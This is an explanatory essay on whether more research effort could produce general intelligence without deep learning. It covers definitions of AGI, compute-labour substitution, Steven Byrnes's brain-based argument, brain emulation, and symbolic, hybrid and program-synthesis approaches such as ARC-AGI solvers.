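# Whether more research effort alone could produce general intelligence without deep learning

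## What the question asks and what counts as another method

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, or to learn it about as fast as they can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s in many ways, including hand-written rules, simulated evolution and models of the brain. Since about 2010, one family of methods, deep learning, has been far more successful than the others, and every leading general-purpose AI system now depends on it. It is an open question whether more research, by people or by AI systems, could produce AGI by some other method.

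Whether more research effort alone could produce general intelligence without deep learning would become a pressing question if deep learning stalled. A stall here means a lasting period in which more computing power, more data and ordinary refinement no longer make deep learning systems much more capable. That has not happened. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an outside research group found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Supposing a stall is still useful for asking what researchers would have left if one happened.

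### General intelligence

Researchers have no agreed definition of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using tasks like those psychologists give to people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience and retain what it has learned. The overall score is old now, but the zero is relevant to the search for other methods.

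AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments from about 2019, uses a stricter standard. It requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A method that matched a person but was very expensive to run would meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues but fail this one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, wrote that the field still lacks a clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and proposed their own list of ten cognitive faculties.

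The second half of the definition given at the start matters most for comparing methods. A system that can learn a new job about as fast as a person will probably pass any of these tests eventually, except perhaps the one about cost.

### Deep learning

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Training starts with mostly random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. Deep learning means training networks with many layers by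 repeating this step many times.

A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017, that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out which parts of the input matter for interpreting each other part. Nearly all large language models are big transformers. Developers first train them to predict the next word or word-piece in an enormous body of text, then train them further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers.

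Language models are one use of transformers, transformers are one kind of deep network, and deep learning is one way of setting the weights of a neural network. The brain is also a network of neurons, but the procedure above did not set its connections, so predicting that general intelligence will use a neural network is different from predicting that it will use deep learning.

### Two readings of "research effort alone"

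Research effort is the work of looking for and testing ideas, measured in researcher-years. Taken strictly, "alone" means that the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed, but it could also mean, more loosely, that more researchers use whatever compute exists, including the data centres that companies built for language models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute used to run experiments, to run AI systems as they do research, and to train the final model. Each could become a bottleneck, as could human labour or data. The strict reading holds all three kinds of compute fixed.

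How much that would hurt depends on whether researchers can make up for missing machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the matter in a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets the weight of compute against labour. The most important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute to a useful degree, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. As σ falls towards 0, compute and labour come closer to working only in fixed proportion.

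Suppose compute and labour start equal and have equal weight, and the number of researchers then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. Effective research effort rises to about 4.6 times its starting level if σ is 2.58, but does not rise if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated roughly those two values from the same data, which covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and the figures for research compute all rest on one ratio reported by OpenAI in 2024. The data also come entirely from companies doing deep learning. The pessimistic version would matter much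 less for a method whose full-sized experiments fit on a small machine, because large experiments would no longer be scarce.

Some people expect such a method. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AGI from scratch. If he is right, freezing compute, as the strict reading does, would be no obstacle. It would be a much greater obstacle for simulated evolution, or for any new kind of network that works well only when it is large.

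Past research gives the strict reading some support. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 innovations behind two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett reports that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more operations than went into training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. However, Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at scale, and all 36 innovations are improvements within deep learning.

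An idea can also take little compute to find but a great deal to become useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both grows with scale. The transformer is therefore evidence for each side, since it was invented using only eight chips but would have changed little if it had been limited to that much hardware.

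*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of a freeze, arguing that some advances also show benefits at small scale and that researchers could keep making those. But this claim is about improving language models, which is far from finding a replacement for deep learning.

The looser reading makes the optimist's case easier to defend. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that the scaling-up has already happened, so a company willing to bet on a new idea could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. But this reading also makes it harder to credit research alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as a source of better algorithms. If they are right, a discovery made with abundant compute is only partly the work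 of the researchers who made it. The looser reading is still probably the better description of what would follow a stall, since the chips would remain available.

AI systems that do research further blur the distinction between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu calculate the size of the AI workforce as the quality of the algorithms, times the compute available for running them, divided by the compute that one AI worker needs. Better algorithms therefore enlarge the workforce without any added compute, so labour can grow even under the strict reading, which holds compute fixed.

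### Where deep learning ends

A method counts as "another method" here if its central learning or reasoning process is not deep learning. A rough test is to remove the trained networks from a system and see how much of its ability remains.

Many proposed replacements for language models fail that test. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the design favoured by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. A language model predicts the next piece of text. LeCun's system would compress what it sees and hears into an abstract summary and make its predictions within that summary. He hopes this will give it a world model, an internal picture of how actions lead to results. That would be a large change, but the system would still be a deep network.

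In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial, error and reward. The basic algorithms date from the 1980s and can run without a neural network. In the ambitious modern versions, however, a deep network does the learning, so they count as deep learning here.

Other methods are clearly not deep learning. A program searcher tries short programs in a formal language, in an order its builders chose, until one fits the examples, and it may contain no neural network. A brain emulation would contain billions of simulated neurons, but their connections would come from a scan of a real brain rather than from gradient descent.

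Hybrids, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, are hard to classify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, counts much of today's AI as hybrid. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a central component of 3,167 lines, made largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He calls Claude Code neurosymbolic, another word for hybrid, and says the same of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, and of any language model that runs code.

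He is right that classical programming is an important part of these systems. But without its language model, Claude Code could not write a program, so by the test of the central process it is deep learning with conventional software around it. AlphaProof is harder to classify because neither its network nor its formal checker would achieve much alone. The network proposes the steps of a proof, the checker accepts or rejects them, and the network also learns from those verdicts.

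So the same event could count as a triumph for another method or as one more success for deep learning, depending on where one draws the line:

| If the first AGI were… | Beyond language models? | Beyond "pure" deep learning? | Central process other than deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a world model trained by gradient descent | yes | no | no |
| a language model with a code interpreter | no | yes | no |
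| a network and a proof checker, trained together | arguable | yes | arguable |
| a hand-built program searcher | yes | yes | yes |
| a brain emulation | yes | yes | yes |

AI Impacts made another distinction, between known techniques and "qualitatively new ideas". Taken literally, it counts old-fashioned program search as a current method and a truly novel kind of deep network as a new idea. In about October 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% probability of yes to Matthew Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The meaning of that figure also depends on definitions, in this case on whether a hybrid counts as "based on" deep learning.

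Whether a system counts as another method depends on how the finished system works, regardless of who or what designed it. If a language model designed a symbolic reasoner that then reached general intelligence, the reasoner would count. A method outside deep learning also need not be small or hand-crafted. A program could build a vast web of explicit concepts from raw data and use as much compute as any language model.

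### Seven routes

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, a 2021 attempt to map the disagreements about advanced AI, divided the possible routes to human-level machines into seven:

- Evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of candidate systems and keep the better ones, up to a full simulation of evolving animals.
- Current deep learning with ordinary improvements.
- Hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods.
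- A cognitive-science approach, which copies the higher-level ways in which human minds learn and develop, probably in combination with deep learning.
- Whole brain emulation, a working software copy of one person's brain, or the simulation of a generic human brain.
- Neuromorphic AGI, which borrows the brain's low-level machinery without reproducing its overall layout.
- Other methods, a place held open for whatever nobody has thought of yet.

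Only evolution and brain emulation fall clearly outside deep learning. Neuromorphic systems fall outside it if they learn by some rule other than gradient descent, hybrids are borderline, and the cognitive-science approach may well turn out to be a form of deep learning. Emulation is also hard to count as research *alone*, since it needs scanning instruments that don't yet exist and years of laboratory work with them. Much of the hope for a different method therefore depends on the last entry, although there is least to say about it.

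### Four positions

People who have considered the question hold roughly four positions. Some argue that because the brain is a general learner specified by a fairly small genome, a compact algorithm unlike today's must exist and researchers could find it. Others put their hopes in symbolic, hybrid and evolutionary methods. A third group credits computing power with most past progress and expects extra researchers to achieve little without extra machines. A fourth thinks a successor to language models may well come but will grow out of deep learning, so they consider it a mistake to wait for general intelligence "without deep learning".

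The factual disagreements are about how far more researchers can make up for fixed compute, whether the missing algorithm is simple enough to test with little compute, how often this kind of search has produced a new paradigm, in AI or in other fields, and whether AI systems can produce the kind of idea that starts one. Other disagreements are only about terminology. If the first general intelligence were a neural network tightly integrated with a proof checker, advocates of hybrids and people who expected a descendant of deep learning would both say they had been right.

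## The case that the brain proves another method exists

People who expect general intelligence to come from a compact algorithm unlike today's deep learning base their case mainly on the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the argument in the most detail. He hopes nobody finds such an algorithm soon, since he expects the resulting AI to be dangerous.

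### From the cortex to an undiscovered algorithm

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and people depend on it for vision, language, planning and deliberate movement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons that differ in type and wiring. He holds that these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start with random connections. He thinks this algorithm, with help from deeper structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia, accounts for most of human intelligence.

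The instructions for growing a brain have to fit in the human genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is less than 800 megabytes for the entire body. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list them one by one and must instead contain rules for growing and learning. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and evolution on the African savannah didn't select for the ability to build rockets, but the same brain design produced farming, science and spaceflight without modification.

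Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and these have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could see, talk and invent as people do. Since no theory has led to such a program, he concludes that a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", has yet to be discovered.

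### Byrnes's estimates

Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip would be enough, and says the new method would need a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Those figures roughly agree, since ten H100s at full speed perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need 23 days to perform 2 × 10²².

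Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of labour covers only the period from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better than people in nearly every field. In the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast based on language models, the same period takes millions of person-years. The work *before* the first impressive results matters more to a question about research effort, and Byrnes gives no figure for that in person-years. He says it will be hard and that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, counting from June 2025, though he adds that nobody knows. He doesn't go above 25 years because the field has changed quickly before. Deep learning was a backwater in 2012, and language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023. He bases the lower limit on his own impression of how far researchers have got.

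Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like system would not learn by imitation. Language models reach high performance quickly by copying human text, but are then harder to push beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he says, and making it much better than any human takes very little more. He also thinks that once someone understands the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing papers on its details will suddenly become useful.

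Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disputed this in a reply to the post. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to reach today's models. He estimated that strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute than play at a skilled human's level. He also expects a weak, inefficient version of any new method to run on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

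Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine perhaps 20 separate innovations, and researchers who had found only some of them might get an AGI that was slow-witted or ruinously expensive. Someone else answered that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. That would explain a sudden breakthrough, but it would also make the algorithm harder to find through research alone, because researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer if a method shows no sign of working until it is complete.

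Byrnes has kept most of these views despite the progress since. In a February 2026 interview, he withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau and conceded that their abilities had probably surpassed what he would have guessed. He still thought there were things they would never do. Over thousands of years, millions of people invented language, mathematics and science with no outside source of training data. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore, could do the same, because they can't keep updating their weights with new knowledge that is actually good.

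In July 2026 he added a note to the original post arguing that efficiency gains in language models, to the extent that they are real, come from those models' dependence on data and compute. The long run of such gains therefore doesn't imply a similarly long period of gradual progress for brain-like AI. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he also defended his view that language models get their abilities mostly from imitation rather than reinforcement learning (RL). One reader replied that it is safer to say that models get their basic concepts from imitation and that RL then reshapes them to varying degrees.

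His compute estimate is hard to check because it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes and how. He has said that the new method would probably put fairly ordinary reinforcement learning on top of a better learning algorithm and a better model of the world. He won't go into much more detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for the technology. That policy is reasonable if he is right, but it leaves outsiders little to examine.

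### What follows from a small genome

A short description limits how complicated an algorithm can be, but it puts little limit on how long people will take to find it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a 100-bit program is one of about 10³⁰ candidates. One commenter estimated that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Researchers use good theory and informative partial successes to narrow the search, but a small genome doesn't guarantee that they will have either.

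A critic of Byrnes worried that evolution may have compressed the genome's information. Compressed data looks like noise and can hold more separate ideas than readable code of the same length. The critic added that cells and the womb contribute machinery of their own. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too and that he doesn't expect anyone to read the algorithm off the genome anyway.

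He prefers a different argument for simplicity. People can learn rocket engineering, although our ancestors met nothing like it except in the broad sense that patterns recur and things are made of other things. He thinks a learning algorithm that assumes only such general facts can't be impossibly intricate. Much of the brain's complexity is also irrelevant, such as the circuits that control the muscles used in vomiting. This argument is more convincing than the one from genome size. However, deep learning also makes few assumptions about its subject matter, so the argument supports a simple general learner but doesn't show that it must differ from the ones we have.

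Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, puts more weight on what animals are born with. He thinks inborn circuits greatly help children learn language, while AI has to learn everything from scratch. If so, a copy of the cortex's learning algorithm alone might learn much more slowly than a child. Byrnes does leave some room for inborn structure. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during the animal's life, and a steering subsystem, which guides that learning, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. Its author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specialised training goals for different parts of the cortex. Researchers might have to rediscover many of those goals too, and the goals could be harder to guess than the learning rule.

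### Whether the cortex already does what neural networks do

The brain proves that a physical system can have general intelligence, but not that this system works differently from deep learning. Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* suspected that the brain works in a similar way. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning researchers have already discovered much about how the cortex works. This reader noted that biological neurons can't carry out gradient descent the way computers usually do, so we might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain. The reader also observed that several newer kinds of network match the transformer without greatly exceeding it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that these networks may have the same limit because they all take the same general approach.

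Another commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack everything beneath the cortex, and AGI would be a language model with extra parts. Byrnes considers the cortex the important part. He had told another reader that engineers already know about the mechanisms found elsewhere in the brain, such as feedback loops and learning from reward, and use them where they help.

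There is decent evidence that people and language models learn differently. Byrnes estimates that a language model trains on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not produce grammar. But this difference could come from what the model was trained to do. A deep network that had to cooperate with others in a shared world might behave less like a text predictor, while still learning by gradient descent.

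Byrnes's description of brain-like AGI leaves open whether it would be a form of deep learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022), he wrote that it would differ from any known algorithm, but that its safety-relevant features would have much in common with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will turn out. The strongest actor-critic systems rely on deep networks, so the new method could still be a form of deep learning even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, the low compute and the sudden arrival.

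Byrnes has also suggested that some tasks have one best algorithm, which different people keep reinventing. His example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its frequencies. If figuring out the world is such a task, researchers might find the brain's algorithm without studying brains. Byrnes doesn't consider this a strong argument, and it can also support the opposite conclusion, because if there is only one best way to learn, deep learning may already be an approximation to it.

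### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that a much more powerful method would be worth a fortune, so somebody would probably have found it already. He concedes that technologies that could be very profitable rarely make sudden leaps that were possible years earlier. He lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the study of cause and effect in statistics, where researchers were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

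In 2025 Byrnes could also cite the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The 167-year wait still supports Byrnes's main point, that people can want something badly for a long time without finding it. Byrnes had suggested that the proof might be short and elegant, but according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the first one ran to 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the argument needed far more mathematics than he had once imagined, though he expects others to simplify it massively. Byrnes had also predicted that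 language models would help to find the next paradigm only as a research tool, much as Google does. That is harder to believe now that Claude has contributed so much to this proof.

Neuroscience is a more worrying precedent for him than mathematics. As he says himself, people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and they have not succeeded. One commenter went further, arguing that if language models stall after showing some intelligence, that gives no reason to think a better method is one insight away.

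Byrnes's main reply is that building brain-like AGI requires much less knowledge than understanding the brain. He compares it to training an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without knowing what any particular connection in the finished network is for. This is a good reason not to count all of neuroscience as a failed attempt at AGI, since most neuroscientists study something else, such as a disease or a particular circuit. But some neuroscientists and AI researchers have looked for the cortex's learning algorithm directly, and their lack of success is evidence that it is hard to find. Byrnes's range of up to 25 years seems to allow for that only partly, though he says even 25 years might be too short.

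### The price of a human lifetime

One can estimate the compute a person uses in growing up by multiplying the brain's operations per second by the seconds in a lifetime. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used a total of roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which is 3 × 10¹⁴ per second over a billion seconds (about 32 years). The total is very uncertain because published estimates of the brain's rate differ by a factor of thousands. Another commenter thought that counting arithmetic was the wrong approach, since moving signals between neurons may limit the brain more than calculating with them does.

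The first commenter estimated that such a training run cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to cost around $30,000 five years later. If the cost fell steadily between those figures, it would be a little over $110,000 at the end of 2026. GPT-4's training compute would have been enough for about 67 such lifetimes.

Cheap runs let researchers learn from failure. If a full-sized test of a new learning algorithm costs $200,000, a laboratory with $20 million can afford 100 of them, and extra researchers can have experiments to run even if nobody builds another data centre. The commenter who gave these prices thought they were one of the better reasons to take seriously the possibility of a new method within ten years, but not enough on their own to justify a probability of AGI above about 25% for that period.

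However, evolution had already shaped the brain before a child starts learning, so forecasters who use the lifetime figure often raise it to allow for that earlier work. A commenter asked why the right number shouldn't be much closer to the compute of evolution as a whole, which had far more data. The reply was that evolution looks extremely inefficient and deserves less weight, but not zero. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, the same as the lifetime estimate, so AI companies have been able to afford runs of this size for at least six years. If the estimate is about right, compute has not been the main obstacle during that time, which fits Byrnes's view that an idea is missing. It would also mean that cheap runs have not been enough to produce the idea.

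### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation, a software copy of one person's brain, would not require a new idea about how to produce intelligence. Engineers would have to scan the brain, translate the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer.

Scanning usually means preserving the brain, cutting it into very thin slices, imaging each slice with an electron microscope, and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Biologists published a nearly complete connectome of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

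A human brain is more than a million times the size of the MICrONS sample. The images of that sample took up about 1,600 terabytes, so images of a human brain at the same resolution would take up about two billion. Producing them would require microscopes that are far faster and cheaper than today's.

Translating a connectome into a working model may be the hardest part. A connectome shows where the connections are, but not fully how strong they are, how each type of neuron responds, or how chemicals circulating in the brain change its behaviour. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for four decades and are still working out how it produces the worm's behaviour. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. Using the FlyWire map and a very simple model of a neuron, researchers predicted which cells would respond when a fly tasted sugar, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions they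 tested. This is still far from a simulated fly that can learn. To supply some of the information a connectome lacks, MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same piece of mouse cortex that they mapped, while the mouse was alive and watching videos.

Computers can already simulate much larger brain models than anyone can yet obtain by scanning. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They assembled its wiring from databases covering many animals, so it was not a copy of any one mouse's cortex, and nobody expected it to think like a mouse.

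More researchers could speed up emulation, but many of them would be building microscopes, preserving tissue and recording from living neurons. Emulation could also help Byrnes's approach, because better maps of the cortex might rule out some of the dozens of rival theories. With a good theory, in turn, the people doing the scanning would know which details they could leave out. Emulation projects already use deep learning for much of the tracing, and they could keep using it even if it stopped improving.

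## The case for symbolic, hybrid and evolutionary methods

Researchers who favour symbolic, hybrid or evolutionary methods already have techniques that work on some problems, so they don't have to wait for advances in neuroscience. They think these techniques could do much more if more people developed them. Most would keep some deep learning, though they disagree about how much.

### What the advocates think is missing

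Gary Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks don't apply abstract rules reliably. A symbol is a code that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. A program can apply a rule about symbols to new cases. Given the rule x = y + 2, it will find the right x for any y. A neural network estimates its answers from examples, so Marcus expects it to make mistakes on cases that differ from those examples.

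In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Gary Marcus gave four reasons for combining deep learning with symbolic methods: much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, deep learning struggled with arithmetic, symbols were better for complex reasoning, and nobody could see why a network gave a particular answer. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

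The points about arithmetic and reasoning are weaker now that language models have improved at both. Language models have also absorbed a great deal of symbolic knowledge by training on text. The complaint about unexplained answers still holds, but it is more a reason to distrust a system than to think it can't be generally intelligent. Marcus replies to the other points that AI improved partly by becoming hybrid, and he gives Claude Code as an example. He would keep deep learning as one component among several, because "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own".

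François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to data. Such a network is good at judging how similar two things are, which is most of what perception and intuition require. He thinks it has almost no ability to find exact shared structure, which is what reasoning requires. For example, a network needs huge amounts of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

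Chollet would keep a lot of deep learning. He thinks the missing half is program synthesis, which he calls deep learning's "complement". In program synthesis, a computer writes programs by searching for ones that fit a set of examples.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, wants to combine more kinds of method than either of them. His project, OpenCog Hyperon, stores knowledge in a large network of explicit concepts and relations. Logical reasoning, evolutionary program search and neural networks all read from and write to this network. When one process gets stuck, another may add something that lets it continue, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. He thinks language models lack sustained reasoning and real originality, and he would use them as part of the system but not as its core. Goertzel has worked on designs of this kind for decades, and none has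 come close to a leading language model in general ability.

Another common complaint is that deep learning needs too much data. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, estimated that the self-play games DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero would take people 44,750 years to play. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has an alternative, active inference, in which an agent holds explicit probabilities for what might be true and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It chooses between plans by adding up two quantities:

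value(π) = E[ln p(o)] + E[KL(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))]

Here π is a plan, o is what the agent would observe if it followed the plan, and s is the hidden state of the world. The first term is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second measures how much the agent expects those observations to change its beliefs q, so it is higher for plans from which the agent expects to learn more.

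In 2025 Friston and others at the company VERSES described AXIOM, a game-playing agent built on these ideas. It represents a scene as a set of objects, adds components to its model when the existing ones don't fit, and merges redundant ones. It uses no neural network or gradient descent. AXIOM learned each of ten simple games within 10,000 steps and matched or beat strong deep learning agents given the same amount of experience. But its designers also made the games, and their plain coloured shapes give an obvious advantage to a method that assumes a world of separate objects.

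### Searching for a program

A small puzzle can illustrate program synthesis. Suppose every grid is two cells by two. In the first example, a red cell at the top left of the input becomes a blue cell at the top right of the output. In the second, a red cell at the bottom left becomes a blue cell at the bottom right. All the other cells are empty. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

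Someone first has to choose a language of operations, which here has four: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, turn it a quarter-turn clockwise, and change red to blue. The computer tries the four one-step programs, and none fits, because the rule both moves a cell and changes its colour. It then tries the 16 two-step programs. "Turn, then recolour" fits the first example but fails on the second, where it puts the blue cell at the top left. "Mirror left to right, then recolour" fits both.

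Longer programs can fit the examples too. In a language with an "if" instruction, a program could just store the two inputs and their outputs, but it would be useless on a third grid. Program search methods therefore favour short programs, since a short program that fits several examples is unlikely to do so by luck. One standard rule is to choose the program p that minimises L(p) + L(D|p), where L(p) is the length of the program in bits and L(D|p) is the number of extra bits needed to correct the program's mistakes on the examples D.

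The difficulty is the number of candidate programs, which is bᵈ when there are b operations to choose from at each of d steps. A more useful language might have 100 operations, which gives a million programs of three steps, 10¹² of six steps and 10²⁰ of ten. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take one second to test all the three-step programs, about 12 days for the six-step programs and roughly three million years for the ten-step programs. A computer 100 times faster could search programs only one step longer in the same time.

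Better ideas can improve program synthesis much more than faster computers can. Chollet suggests that AI systems should save useful pieces of program in a shared library. If a common three-step combination becomes a single new operation, a six-step program that contains it shrinks to four steps, and the number of candidate programs falls from 10¹² to about 10⁸. Researchers could make gains of that size on existing machines. That makes program synthesis one of the better prospects if research effort grows while compute stays fixed, although finding the right pieces to save is itself a hard search problem.

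Chollet also wants neural networks to steer the search, much as programmers use experience to judge which approaches are worth trying. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) tested a version of this in a controlled experiment on grid puzzles. A network built each program step by step, taking into account how earlier steps had changed the grid. This method composed new solutions better than all the others tested, including one that briefly retrained a language model on the examples in each puzzle. Ouellette suspects that such retraining mostly brings out what the model had already learned. The result is good evidence for hybrids, but it doesn't support doing without deep learning, because the winning method depended on a trained network.

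Engineers already build hybrids. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used networks to decide which sequences of moves a conventional search program should explore. Waymo's self-driving cars use networks to recognise what is around them and feed the results into a three-dimensional street model that engineers designed. People wrote the symbolic part of both systems by hand, but Chollet expects future systems to learn that part as well.

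### AlexNot and the ARC puzzles

In 2018 and 2019, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and assumes only basic concepts such as counting and movement. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. People who solved its puzzles in Chollet's experiments took about five minutes on average.

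In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested how far they could get on these puzzles without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, runs an evolutionary search, varying candidate programs and keeping those that best compress the examples. Pattern-matchers based on the same kind of basic concepts guide the search towards promising changes. AlexNot produces a range of possible answers, each with an approximate probability.

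Case and Danger supplied the operations and pattern-matchers, and Claude helped them with the code and research. AlexNot works out the rule of each puzzle itself, but its general knowledge of grids comes from its designers. A language model also starts with equivalent knowledge, which it gets from its training data.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. Each task took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this result on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists those entries' scores as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. They cost about 20 cents a task, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot.

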